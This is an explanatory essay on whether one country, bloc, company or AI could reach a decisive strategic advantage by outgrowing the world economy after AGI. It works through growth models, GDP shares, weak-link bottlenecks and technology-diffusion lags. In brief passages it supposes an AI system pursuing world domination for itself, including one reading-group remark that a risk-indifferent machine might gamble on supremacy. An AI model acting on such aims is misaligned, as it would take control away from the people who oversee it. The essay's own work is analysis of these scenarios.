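# Economic growth and technology diffusion as routes to decisive strategic advantage

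## What a decisive strategic advantage is and how economic size could bring one

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people. The actor may be a country, a bloc of countries, a company or an AI system acting for itself.

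Much of the debate over AI policy now involves the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* observes that many people in that debate assume an actor with a sufficiently superior AI could disempower any opponent. People usually imagine this happening by military means, but economic growth could offer a more peaceful route. If one country's economy grew faster than all the others for long enough, it would end up producing nearly all of the world's output, and it might then be able to dominate the rest without having conquered anyone. Rising to that position through growth is called "outgrowing the world."

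Tom Davidson sets out the case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Ordinary growth has never enabled a country to do this. The essay assumes that AGI (artificial general intelligence) exists, meaning AI that can do essentially all the work humans can, and that machines take over physical labour as well as office work.

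### Having the advantage and using it

Under Bostrom's definition, an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. A common illustration is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the first Soviet test in 1949. Participants disagreed about this case in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014). JoshuaFox thought the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Lumifer doubted this, arguing that the loss of a few cities would hardly have crippled a country that had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942.

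Lumifer objected that the United States never had the advantage. A third participant, Larks, used Bostrom's point about risk aversion to explain why a government might hold back even if it had the advantage or nearly had it. Larks argued that a government offered an even chance of world supremacy or destruction would probably decline, while a machine indifferent to risk might accept. Grace added that even if the whole country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

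A country with 99% of world output would likewise be able to dominate the others, but might leave them alone. Their independence would still depend on its choices, so having the advantage matters even where nobody expects conquest. Bostrom calls a world with a single supreme decision-maker a singleton, which could regulate everything or almost nothing.

The strength needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require safety from attack, including attacks that nobody can mount yet. A state that could destroy all its rivals only by being destroyed itself would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

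### Related terms

A large lead, meaning a wide gap between one actor and the next, is one of several weaker conditions that resemble a decisive strategic advantage. If American output is eight times British output, the United States has a large lead, but Britain is still a sovereign state with its own nuclear weapons.

A hegemon goes further by shaping the rules of trade and security, which other states mostly follow out of interest, dependence or fear. But those states keep their governments and armies, and they can refuse to follow the rules if they accept the consequences. If someone held a decisive strategic advantage, other states could refuse only as long as the holder tolerated it.

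A monopoly is control over the supply of one thing. The Dutch company ASML makes machines needed to produce advanced chips, which gives the company and its government a lot of leverage over chipmakers, but not control over the world. A monopoly on something as broadly useful as AGI might come much closer, though its owner would still have to use the monopoly to gain control over people who don't want to obey.

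Military superiority is the ability to defeat an opponent's forces. A superior state may still be unable to impose its will on a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike (a second-strike capability).

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, introduced the most recent of these terms. A "decisive economic advantage" is an economic regime in which a leader's gap over a follower widens through its own feedback. The term describes how the gap is changing, whereas Bostrom's term describes a position. A gap can widen for years while the follower can still defend itself, and an actor with a sufficiently powerful weapon might dominate the world even as its economy shrinks.

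### Why exponential growth is not enough

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in every period. An economy that grows by about 2.3% a year doubles every 30 years, which is roughly the pace Forethought gives for countries in recent history.

Suppose that American output is eight times British output and that both economies double every 30 years. After the first 30 years the United States produces 16 units and Britain 2. After 300 years the figures are 8,192 and 1,024. The absolute difference has grown from 7 units to 7,168, yet the ratio is still eight to one. In symbols, if the two economies start at A₀ and B₀ and both grow at rate g, then at time t

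A(t) / B(t) = A₀e^(gt) / B₀e^(gt) = A₀ / B₀.

Growth does not make any country dominant if all countries grow at the same rate, however high that rate is. If every country began growing at 30% a year tomorrow, all of them would become rich very quickly, but each would keep its current share of world output.

A difference in growth rates changes the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's, but a small difference changes it slowly. With continuous compounding, if the leader grows at rate g_A and everyone else at g_B, the ratio is multiplied by e^((g_A − g_B)t) after t years. A country that starts with a quarter of world output and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest would reach 99% after about 570 years. With a margin of ten percentage points, it would take about 57 years, if the margin lasted that long.

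A country can outgrow the world only if its growth advantage is very large, lasts for centuries, or increases as the country pulls ahead. Davidson's case relies on the third possibility, through accelerating growth. Growth accelerates when its percentage rate rises over time, so that a bigger economy also grows faster.

### Who holds how much of the world economy

The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all the final goods and services produced in a country in a year. To compare countries, economists convert their GDP into a common unit in one of two standard ways.

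One way to compare countries' output is to convert it to dollars at market exchange rates, which shows what the output would fetch in dollars and is a fair guide to how much a country can buy abroad. The other is to convert at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices. A haircut in Chengdu costs far fewer dollars than the same haircut in Chicago, so it adds less to world output at market exchange rates, but the two count equally at PPP. According to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, high prices raise North America's share of world GDP at market rates by nearly ten percentage points, and the share of all high-income economies by nearly sixteen.

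The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes estimates on both bases. Its October 2026 forecasts, reproduced in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), put 2026 GDP at market exchange rates at $32.64 trillion for the United States, $21.55 trillion for China and just over $128 trillion for the world. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, gives PPP shares for 2025. It lists the 21 countries of the euro area at 11.4% but doesn't list the European Union as a whole. The EU figures in the table below come from Statistics Times (2026), which used the IMF's October 2025 forecasts for 2026. They are $22.5 trillion at market rates and, at PPP, about 5% less than the American figure.

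| Economy | Share of world GDP at market exchange rates | Share of world GDP at PPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 25% | 14.6% |
| European Union | about 18% | about 14% |
| China | about 17% | 19.6% |

The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, but China has the largest at purchasing power parity. An argument that the largest economy will increase its lead over the others therefore applies to a different country depending on the measure.

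The choice of measure also affects which groups of countries produce more than half of world output. Forethought says the United States and its allies already do. That claim is harder to support at purchasing power parity, where the 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced, which include the United States and most of its wealthy allies, produce 39.4% of world output.

### Why GDP does not measure the capacity to grow

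Further growth depends on the ability to make more of the things production requires, such as chips, power stations, machine tools and robots, and on knowing how to build and run them. Neither version of GDP measures this ability or knowledge.

GDP is the value of a year's output, whatever the output is. A trillion dollars' worth of restaurant meals counts as much as a trillion dollars' worth of factory equipment, though only the equipment adds to what the economy can produce next year. GDP also includes no deduction for depreciation, according to the World Bank definition that accompanies FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World (NYGDPMKTPCDWLD)*. A country that spends heavily just to replace worn-out machines can therefore report a high GDP while its stock of machines does not grow.

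Each conversion distorts the comparison differently. Exchange rates move with interest rates and investor sentiment, so a fall in the dollar shrinks the American share of world GDP even if American output hasn't changed. PPP avoids that problem and is the better guide to the volume of goods and services a country produces at home. But a country that needs foreign lithography machines has to pay for them at the market exchange rate, so low prices for services at home don't help it buy them.

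A deeper problem, which Forethought acknowledges, is that simple growth models treat output as one interchangeable quantity. Real economies need many distinct products, such as roads, solar panels, robots and the machines that print chips, and no country makes all the essential ones. A country with a third of world GDP that cannot make advanced chips may be in a worse position than a much smaller economy that can. In place of GDP shares, Sytsma models the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI technology, how intensively they use it, their hardware and, in some versions, their capital.

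AGI would again change which capacities matter. Today's GDP shares depend heavily on human workforces, and the IMF puts China at 17.5% of the world's population and the United States at 4.3%. If AI and robots could do the work, a large population would matter less and chips, energy and factories would matter more, so current GDP shares are only a rough starting point for the argument.

### The argument in six premises

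The claim that a country, bloc or company could reach a decisive strategic advantage mainly by growing breaks down into six premises.

1. Growth accelerates with size. With AGI, an economy can turn output into more labour by building chips and robots, and that labour produces more output. The larger economy then has the higher percentage growth rate.
2. The acceleration goes on for long enough. If it stopped early and everyone settled at the same steady rate, the leader would keep a fixed multiple of the others' output and go no further. Forethought reckons that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy.
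3. The leader holds enough of the world's productive capacity. Countries outside the leading economy can trade with one another and grow as a single larger unit, so the essay sets the threshold at more than half of world GDP.
4. Technology does not reach followers fast enough to cancel the lead. The leader has to invent what followers may be able to buy, copy or steal.
5. Rivals do not stop the process. They would see the gap opening, perhaps years ahead, and could respond with sabotage or with preventive war, meaning a war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.
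6. Economic share converts into power over others. The leader must be able to turn its output into the means of making other states comply, nuclear-armed states among them.

The argument depends on all of these, and they affect one another. A leader that restricts trade to keep its technology at home may give its rivals a reason to intervene. A very rapid acceleration would leave both imitators and adversaries less time to act.

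Davidson's essay makes the economic case, based on growth, relative size and the spread of technology. It excludes military intervention, so it does not consider whether the leader could win by force. Davidson describes the work as speculative and its conclusions as lightly held.

The essay's scenario ends with a leader producing more than 99% of global output. A decisive strategic advantage might require a much smaller share, or even that share might not be enough to bring one. Participants in the 2014 reading group had already debated this when discussing an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant, diegocaleiro, thought this far too demanding, because controlling a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, could be enough. Paul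 Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a 10,000-fold rise would still leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. (A 10,000-fold rise comes to $10 trillion, about 8% of world output in 2025.) Christiano also thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing everyone else's.

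## How accelerating growth could widen a lead

Large countries today do not generally grow faster than small ones. The idea that they would after AGI, and for long enough to matter, depends on a feedback loop that becomes possible only once machines can replace workers.

### From output to labour and back

A country can invest part of its output in more machines, but it can't expand its workforce the same way. As it adds machines, there are fewer workers to run each one, so each new machine adds less output than the one before. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), human labour has always limited output in this way, but the limit would lift if AI and dexterous robots could take over almost all skilled work. The economy could then repeat the following loop.

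1. It spends part of its output on chips, power stations and robots.
2. The chips and robots do work, so the labour supply grows along with the stock of machines.
3. More labour and more machines produce more output.
4. Some of the new labour does research, which makes chips, robots and factories better or cheaper, so the next round of spending buys more labour than the last.

The first three steps would make growth fast, but they would not make it accelerate. If twice the machines and twice the labour produce twice the output, economies of every size grow at the same percentage rate. Research changes this because a whole economy can reuse an idea. Once engineers design a better robot arm, every factory in the country can use it, and a bigger economy can pay for more engineers. If an economy doubles all its inputs, including researchers, its output more than doubles. Economists call this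 increasing returns to scale.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Erdil and Besiroglu, shows that standard models of research-driven growth generally predict accelerating growth once an economy can turn output into labour. The review adds that growth could become explosive even without increasing returns, though it would not then favour the larger economy.

Suppose output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines, including those that supply labour, and A is the level of technology. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, K grows at the rate sA, which is constant when technology is fixed. If technology improves with the size of the economy, so that A = Y^ω for some ω between 0 and 1, the growth rate of output rises in proportion to Y^ω. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a result of this form in a model where the economy automates more tasks as it accumulates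 data. In that model, output becomes unbounded in finite time for any ω above zero.

So the acceleration comes from technology, the part of the loop that a follower can copy. Davidson's basic case leaves out both copying and trade.

### Two economies on the same curve

Forethought illustrates the argument with a hyperbolic equation,

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate.

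If economy A has an output of 60, economy B has an output of 40, and k is 0.001, A starts out growing at 6% a year and B at 4%.

| Years | Output of A | Output of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Very little happens for a decade, and then nearly everything happens in the last two years. Turning the equation upside down shows why. It becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt, so the reciprocals of the two outputs fall by the same amount each year and the difference between them never changes:

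1/B − 1/A = 1/40 − 1/60 = 1/120.

As A grows, 1/A shrinks towards zero and B approaches 120 without passing it. A reaches 99% of the total when its output is about 11,760, roughly 200 times its starting level, by which point B has less than tripled.

The equation gives A an infinite output after 16 years and 8 months. No real economy can do that, so the equation must stop describing A before then. At the 99% mark, infinite output is only about a month away, and A's next doubling would take only two weeks.

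Measured in years, the gap between the two economies stays the same. B reaches A's starting size after 8 years and 4 months, then follows A's path with that delay. The delay matters increasingly because A does more and more in that time. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post about poor countries adopting AI late, compares this to a cycling race. When riders reach a downhill stretch, the distance between them grows even if they all pedal equally hard, because each covers more road per second.

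### How far growth has to run

The 200-fold expansion assumes that the growth rate rises in proportion to output. If it rises only with the square root of output, the larger economy has to expand about 1,600-fold to reach 99%. With a cube root, it has to expand about 16,000-fold, and with a tenth root, about 300 billion-fold. Growth accelerates in all of these cases, and output in the model becomes infinite in finite time. But the weaker the link between size and growth, the more the leader has to expand before its rival becomes insignificant.

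There may not be room for that much growth. A 200-fold expansion of the American economy would bring it to about $6,500 trillion a year at today's prices, about fifty times current world output. Land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth, as Cunningham concedes in *Taking AGI Literally*, an otherwise very bullish draft essay on the economics of AGI.

Growth might instead stop accelerating at some top speed, long before the economy runs out of materials. The final gap would then depend on how much the leader grows at top speed in a period as long as its lead. In the example, the 50% advantage amounts to a lead of 8 years and 4 months. Forethought starts from today's growth of about 3% a year, which makes the same advantage a lead of 14 years. The table shows where the leader's share would settle in each case, assuming both economies eventually reach the top speed and stay there,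 still without trade or copying.

| Top speed of growth | Leader's final share, 8⅓ years ahead | Leader's final share, 14 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 70% | 80% |
| 30% a year | 92% | 98.5% |
| Doubling every two years | 95% | 99.2% |
| Doubling every year | 99.7% | 99.99% |

Davidson therefore requires that output eventually double every couple of years. At that rate, output doubles seven times in fourteen years, creating a 128-fold gap. Even growth of 10% a year, which would surprise economists, would leave the smaller economy with at least a fifth of the total.

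### What the long record shows

Growth has accelerated before. Broadberry estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that British output per person grew 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. Later growth was faster still. Michael Kremer argued in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) that for most of history the world's population grew faster the larger it was, because more people have more ideas. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, the closest historical parallel to Davidson's economies without trade or diffusion. He found that technology advanced faster in the regions that began with more people.

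Usable national accounts reach back to medieval times for only some countries, and earlier world totals in this record are largely educated guesses. Such data can fit either a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years or a single jump around 1800, and only the smooth acceleration supports the idea that size itself drives growth.

The modern record is much better and points the other way. Jones writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. An economy growing at that rate becomes about twenty times larger over that period, and under Davidson's equation its growth rate would also have risen twentyfold, to 40%.

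Proponents of acceleration reply that AGI would restore an old link between output and labour. In poor farming societies, more output meant more surviving children, and so more workers. That link broke when families in rich countries began to have fewer children, but an economy with AGI could always add labour by building more chips. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it makes the modern data neutral at best, and it leaves the case for acceleration resting on models of an economy that nobody has observed.

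### Weak links

The main argument against a fast acceleration is that tasks machines can't yet do would limit growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a large set of essential tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. The scarcest task, which they call a weak link, limits total output even if everything else is unlimited.

Suppose that AI performs a set of tasks with infinite productivity, and that those tasks now make up a share s of GDP. Output then rises by a factor of

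(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, doing all of it infinitely well raises GDP by just under 20%. The answer is very sensitive to σ, though: GDP rises by half if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation feed back into research and run the model forward. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% in 2030, nears 10% in 2040 and explodes before 2060. In both versions, growth explodes only if machines take over the last weak links. If people must always do about 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get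 better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

These numbers rest on a shaky measurement. The two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool how many tasks industries had automated since 1950, and they acknowledge the weakness by calling the result a "heroic measurement". When they halve the automation rates it gave, the yearly advantage of machines over people in American business drops from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

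Permanent weak links would make it hard for a leader to outgrow its rivals. Once machines have made every other task abundant, output in the model depends on how many people are available for the remaining tasks and how well they do them. A leader's chips and factories would then give it no lasting advantage in growth, and a large population would matter a great deal.

Cunningham replies that an economy with such bottlenecks doesn't yet have AGI, since the essay defines AGI as the ability to do every human task, including physical ones. The essay's calculation starts with 100 million machine workers and doubles their number every year. Cunningham says that doubling total labour would raise GDP by a third. But under the textbook formula and the two-thirds labour share that the essay assumes, the increase is 59%, because 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. Since capital would also accumulate, output would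 soon roughly double each year.

Cunningham thinks slow adoption makes little difference. Even if actual output closed only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, it would more than double in five years, while potential output would rise to 32 times the starting level. But the calculation assumes that the machine workforce doubles at the same rate whatever the country's size, so it gives a large country no advantage over a small one.

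Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when full automation will arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the disagreement largely to bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible but expects it only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Physical work seems the most likely to remain unautomated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that people would still have work, even with unlimited computing power, if a single essential physical task were impossible to automate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out, however, that once AI had made cognitive labour cheap, the rewards for automating manual labour would be enormous, and AI systems could work on the problem.

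### AI research as an early test

AI companies already use AI to develop better AI, which is one part of the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states the condition for this to accelerate in terms of a rate of return, the number of times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If this number is less than one, the gains from each step are too small to sustain the pace, and progress slows.

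*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) concludes that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching it. It estimates that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible bottlenecks: people for the parts of research that AI can't do, data, and computing power for experiments, training and running the automated researchers.

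The companies' own reports are mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

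Later evidence leans towards acceleration. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at DeepMind, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the errors OpenAI's base models make in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the four years before.

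Faster AI research could give the leading country a much larger head start in cognitive labour, but the country would still have to build power stations and robots to turn that head start into faster economic growth.

### How quickly robots and factories could double

Few people have estimated how fast growth could become. Davidson estimates that soon after AGI, the stock of physical capital would double in about a year, and that at the limits of technology it would perhaps double in weeks.

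Forethought estimates that the world has roughly $400 trillion of productive capital and produces about $100 trillion of output a year. If the world reinvested all of that output and never had to replace worn-out capital, its capital would grow by 25% a year and double in a little under three years. To double in one year under the same conditions, it would need to produce nearly three times as much output from each dollar of capital than it does today. If it invested only a fifth of its output, which is closer to normal, it would need to produce about fourteen times as much.

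AI might supply much of the acceleration. Machines that now sit idle for lack of workers could run day and night, and better designs could make each factory more productive. These changes make it conceivable that an economy could double in a year, but nobody has measured growth close to that rate for a whole economy. To widen its lead, the leader would also have to reach that rate well before its followers.

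A country's official GDP growth could also understate how quickly its stock of robots and factories is growing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes growth in physical production from growth in GDP, which becomes hard to measure when AI brings many new kinds of product.

### What economists expect

Most economists expect much slower growth than this. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. They also asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median forecast for annual growth in the late 2040s rose to 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among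 AI specialists.

The economists explained their answers by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that shortages of energy, chips and data centres could slow the spread of AI. They also expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to offset some of the gains. Cunningham finds these answers hard to reconcile with the scenario, in which AI comes close to full AGI in 2030 and its effects have another twenty years to build up.

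Under these forecasts, a leader could not outgrow the world. If growth rose to 5.3% a year and stayed there, a leader with 60% of output and a 14-year lead would end up with about 68% of output.

Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several scenarios. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates imply that AI adds about 0.12% a year to GDP for ten years. At the high end, the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give explosive growth by 2100 about a 50% chance if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. The low and high estimates differ partly because Acemoglu considered the limited AI that firms might realistically adopt within a decade, while Aschenbrenner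 considered machines that can do nearly everything.

Recent American data are inconclusive. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, as Axios reported in November, partly because companies were spending so much on AI infrastructure. That is fast for the United States, but it is only one quarter, and building data centres raises GDP whether or not they later produce much. Output per hour worked would be a better sign of the feedback. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found it was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years.

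### Britain's rise as a precedent

Davidson's argument requires a country to produce more than half of world output before accelerating growth alone can extend its lead, and the United States produces about a quarter. Davidson argues that a technological lead could close this gap, noting that Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight would give the United States 72% of world output. The same calculation would give China two thirds.

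The dates weaken the comparison. In Forethought's footnote, Britain's share of world output rises from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900, but the first two and a half centuries of that period came before the Industrial Revolution. Angus Maddison's estimates in *The World Economy* (2001) put Britain at about 3% of world output in 1700 and 9% in 1870, so its share roughly tripled over the period people usually have in mind.

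An eightfold rise over 400 years requires growing only about half a percentage point a year faster than the rest of the world. Broadberry describes even Britain's growth from 1700 to 1870 as not particularly fast and attributes the country's success to resilience, meaning that its economy seldom shrank. To repeat the rise in twenty years, the United States would have to outgrow the rest of the world by about ten percentage points a year. AGI might make that possible, but the British case is not evidence that it would.

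Britain began with a hundredth of the world economy and overtook far larger economies through better technology and steadier growth. Its experience supports the idea that a technological lead can greatly raise a country's share of the world economy, but it is not evidence that growth speeds up with size.

Britain also lost its lead. By the late nineteenth century other countries were copying British industry, despite earlier bans on exporting machinery, and by the start of the twentieth the United States had a higher income per person than Britain. Broadberry argues that the United States and Germany overtook Britain largely because their workers moved out of farming later. At its peak Britain produced less than a tenth of world output.

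### A second Great Divergence?

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the widening economic gap between the industrialising countries and the rest of the world. In January 2026 the White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which raises the question of whether AI will bring a second one.

The council measured AI inputs and use. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies, although the council cites an estimate of $56 billion in Chinese public spending for 2025. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of that capacity. It had also produced 154 of the 331 large AI systems that existed in 2024.

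Other figures in the same document suggest that the technology has spread widely. The United States accounted for only 19% of ChatGPT traffic, and middle-income countries accounted for half of all generative AI use in 2024, but poor countries accounted for under 1%.

None of this shows that AI is making national outputs diverge. The council notes that the past 25 years were a time of convergence, with many developing countries growing faster than the richest ones. It reports that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 countries. But the members range from Japan to Qatar, and the council doesn't separate the effect of AI from the many other reasons such countries grow at different rates.

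The council's table of forecasts doesn't cover the gap between countries. Its estimates, which run from about 1% to 45%, are for the United States or the world as a whole. The top figure also isn't comparable with the others. It comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson and is a yearly growth rate in an economy where machines can do all human work, while the others are one-off increases in the level of GDP. The council places AGI outside the scope of its analysis, so it doesn't cover the only case in which Davidson's feedback would operate. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the Economic Report that followed in April 2026, repeats the question and the estimates and also excludes AGI.

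The council's most telling evidence on the prospects of a runaway lead is a Microsoft finding that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that the last of them, Israel, was 11 months behind the American frontier. This is a delay in model quality, which is different from a delay in using AI across an economy. But if the leader's whole advantage were an 11-month head start, its output would have to double about every seven weeks to become 99 times as large as the follower's.

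## How technology spreads to followers

How long a follower lags behind the leader depends on how it gets the leader's technology. Buying the technology is usually quickest. A country that can't make jet engines can still import aircraft, so sales spread the use of a technology long before they spread the ability to make it.

Publication spreads knowledge through scientific papers, patents and sometimes product announcements. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and included a graph showing that the model did better with more computing power per question. Davidson thinks this announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, four months later.

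Engineers can also reverse-engineer a product by taking it apart to work out how to make it. People bring knowledge with them when they move. Morris Chang spent 25 years at the American chipmaker Texas Instruments before founding TSMC in Taiwan, which now makes most of the world's advanced chips. Spies can obtain what nobody would sell, though this may save less time than expected. The Soviet Union had agents inside the American atomic bomb programme and still tested its first bomb four years after the Americans.

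Companies also take technology abroad by producing there. *Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) summarises the economist Raymond Vernon's 1966 account of this. Firms develop new products in rich countries, where they find researchers and wealthy customers, and make them there at first. Once the production methods are routine, most manufacturing moves to lower-wage countries, through transfer or imitation.

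### Why copying is usually cheaper

An inventor has to pay for the failed attempts as well as the successful one, while a copier already knows that the product can exist and that people want it, and may have one to examine.

Copying still takes money and skill. In Grossman and Helpman's model, a firm that wants to copy a product must hire people to learn how to make it, and does so only if later profits will cover their wages. The countries with the most skill are often the leaders. The UN intellectual property agency's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* reports that American inventors take an average of three years to build on a breakthrough from India, while Indian inventors take 11. It also reports that the United States reuses 70% of new technologies from China within five years, while China reuses less than 5% of those from the United States.

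That last comparison is hard to reconcile with China's industrial record. Patents may be a poor measure here, since a factory that copies a foreign machine has no reason to apply for one. But if the figures are even roughly right, diffusion helps leaders as well as followers.

### What a lag costs the follower

Suppose that a follower retraces the leader's path exactly, but L years later. Its output today is what the leader's was L years ago. If the leader's economy doubles every D years, it has doubled L/D times since then, so it is larger than the follower's by a factor of

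2^(L/D).

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 30 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.02 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 3 years | 1.07 | 8 | 4,096 | 69 billion |

At today's growth rates, a country six months behind the leader is about 1% poorer, a negligible difference. If economies doubled every month, the same lag would make the leader's economy 64 times as large as the follower's. The leader would produce 99% of the two countries' combined output if the lag were about 6.6 doubling times. With a six-month lag, the leader's economy would have to double every four weeks or faster to reach that share.

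The formula takes the lag as fixed. Much of the dispute is over whether it would stay fixed while everything else sped up.

### How long the lags have been

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) added mobile networks, electric cars and renewable energy, and found an average of 41 years.

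These averages combine very different cases, as some of the estimates by Fink and colleagues show.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
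| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lags start at the date of invention, so they include the time the leader took to adopt the technology and overstate how far followers are behind it. Solar power's 56-year lag starts with the first silicon cell in 1954, when solar power was too expensive almost everywhere. A comparison between two countries is closer to the lag the formula uses. Fink and colleagues note that Vietnam reached the United States' 1980 level of personal computers per head in 1994, a lag of 14 years.

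The estimates are also rougher than they look. Fink and colleagues could use only 57% of their country-technology pairs, because the rest gave implausible or imprecise dates. Among the remaining pairs, the kind of technology explains about twice as much of the variation in lags as the country does.

A technology can reach a country without many people using it. Comin and Mestieri found that countries outside the West used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as Western countries did. Over two centuries, the delays before rich and poor countries adopted new technologies converged, but the intensity of use diverged. They estimate that these trends together widened the income gap between Western and other countries 2.9-fold between 1820 and 2000, compared with an actual widening of 3.9-fold. Differences in adoption delays accounted for much of the widening in the nineteenth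 century, and differences in intensity of use accounted for much of it in the twentieth.

Followers can apparently fall further behind for a century even when nobody keeps the technology secret. This pattern may not last. Fink and colleagues found that developing countries use 3G networks about as intensively as advanced ones and 4G networks more so, but their data for these networks count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it.

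Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. The overall gap between countries could still widen if each new technology opens a new gap. They also found that national rankings barely change from one technology to the next, so the same countries tend to lead each time.

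### Catching up after 1945

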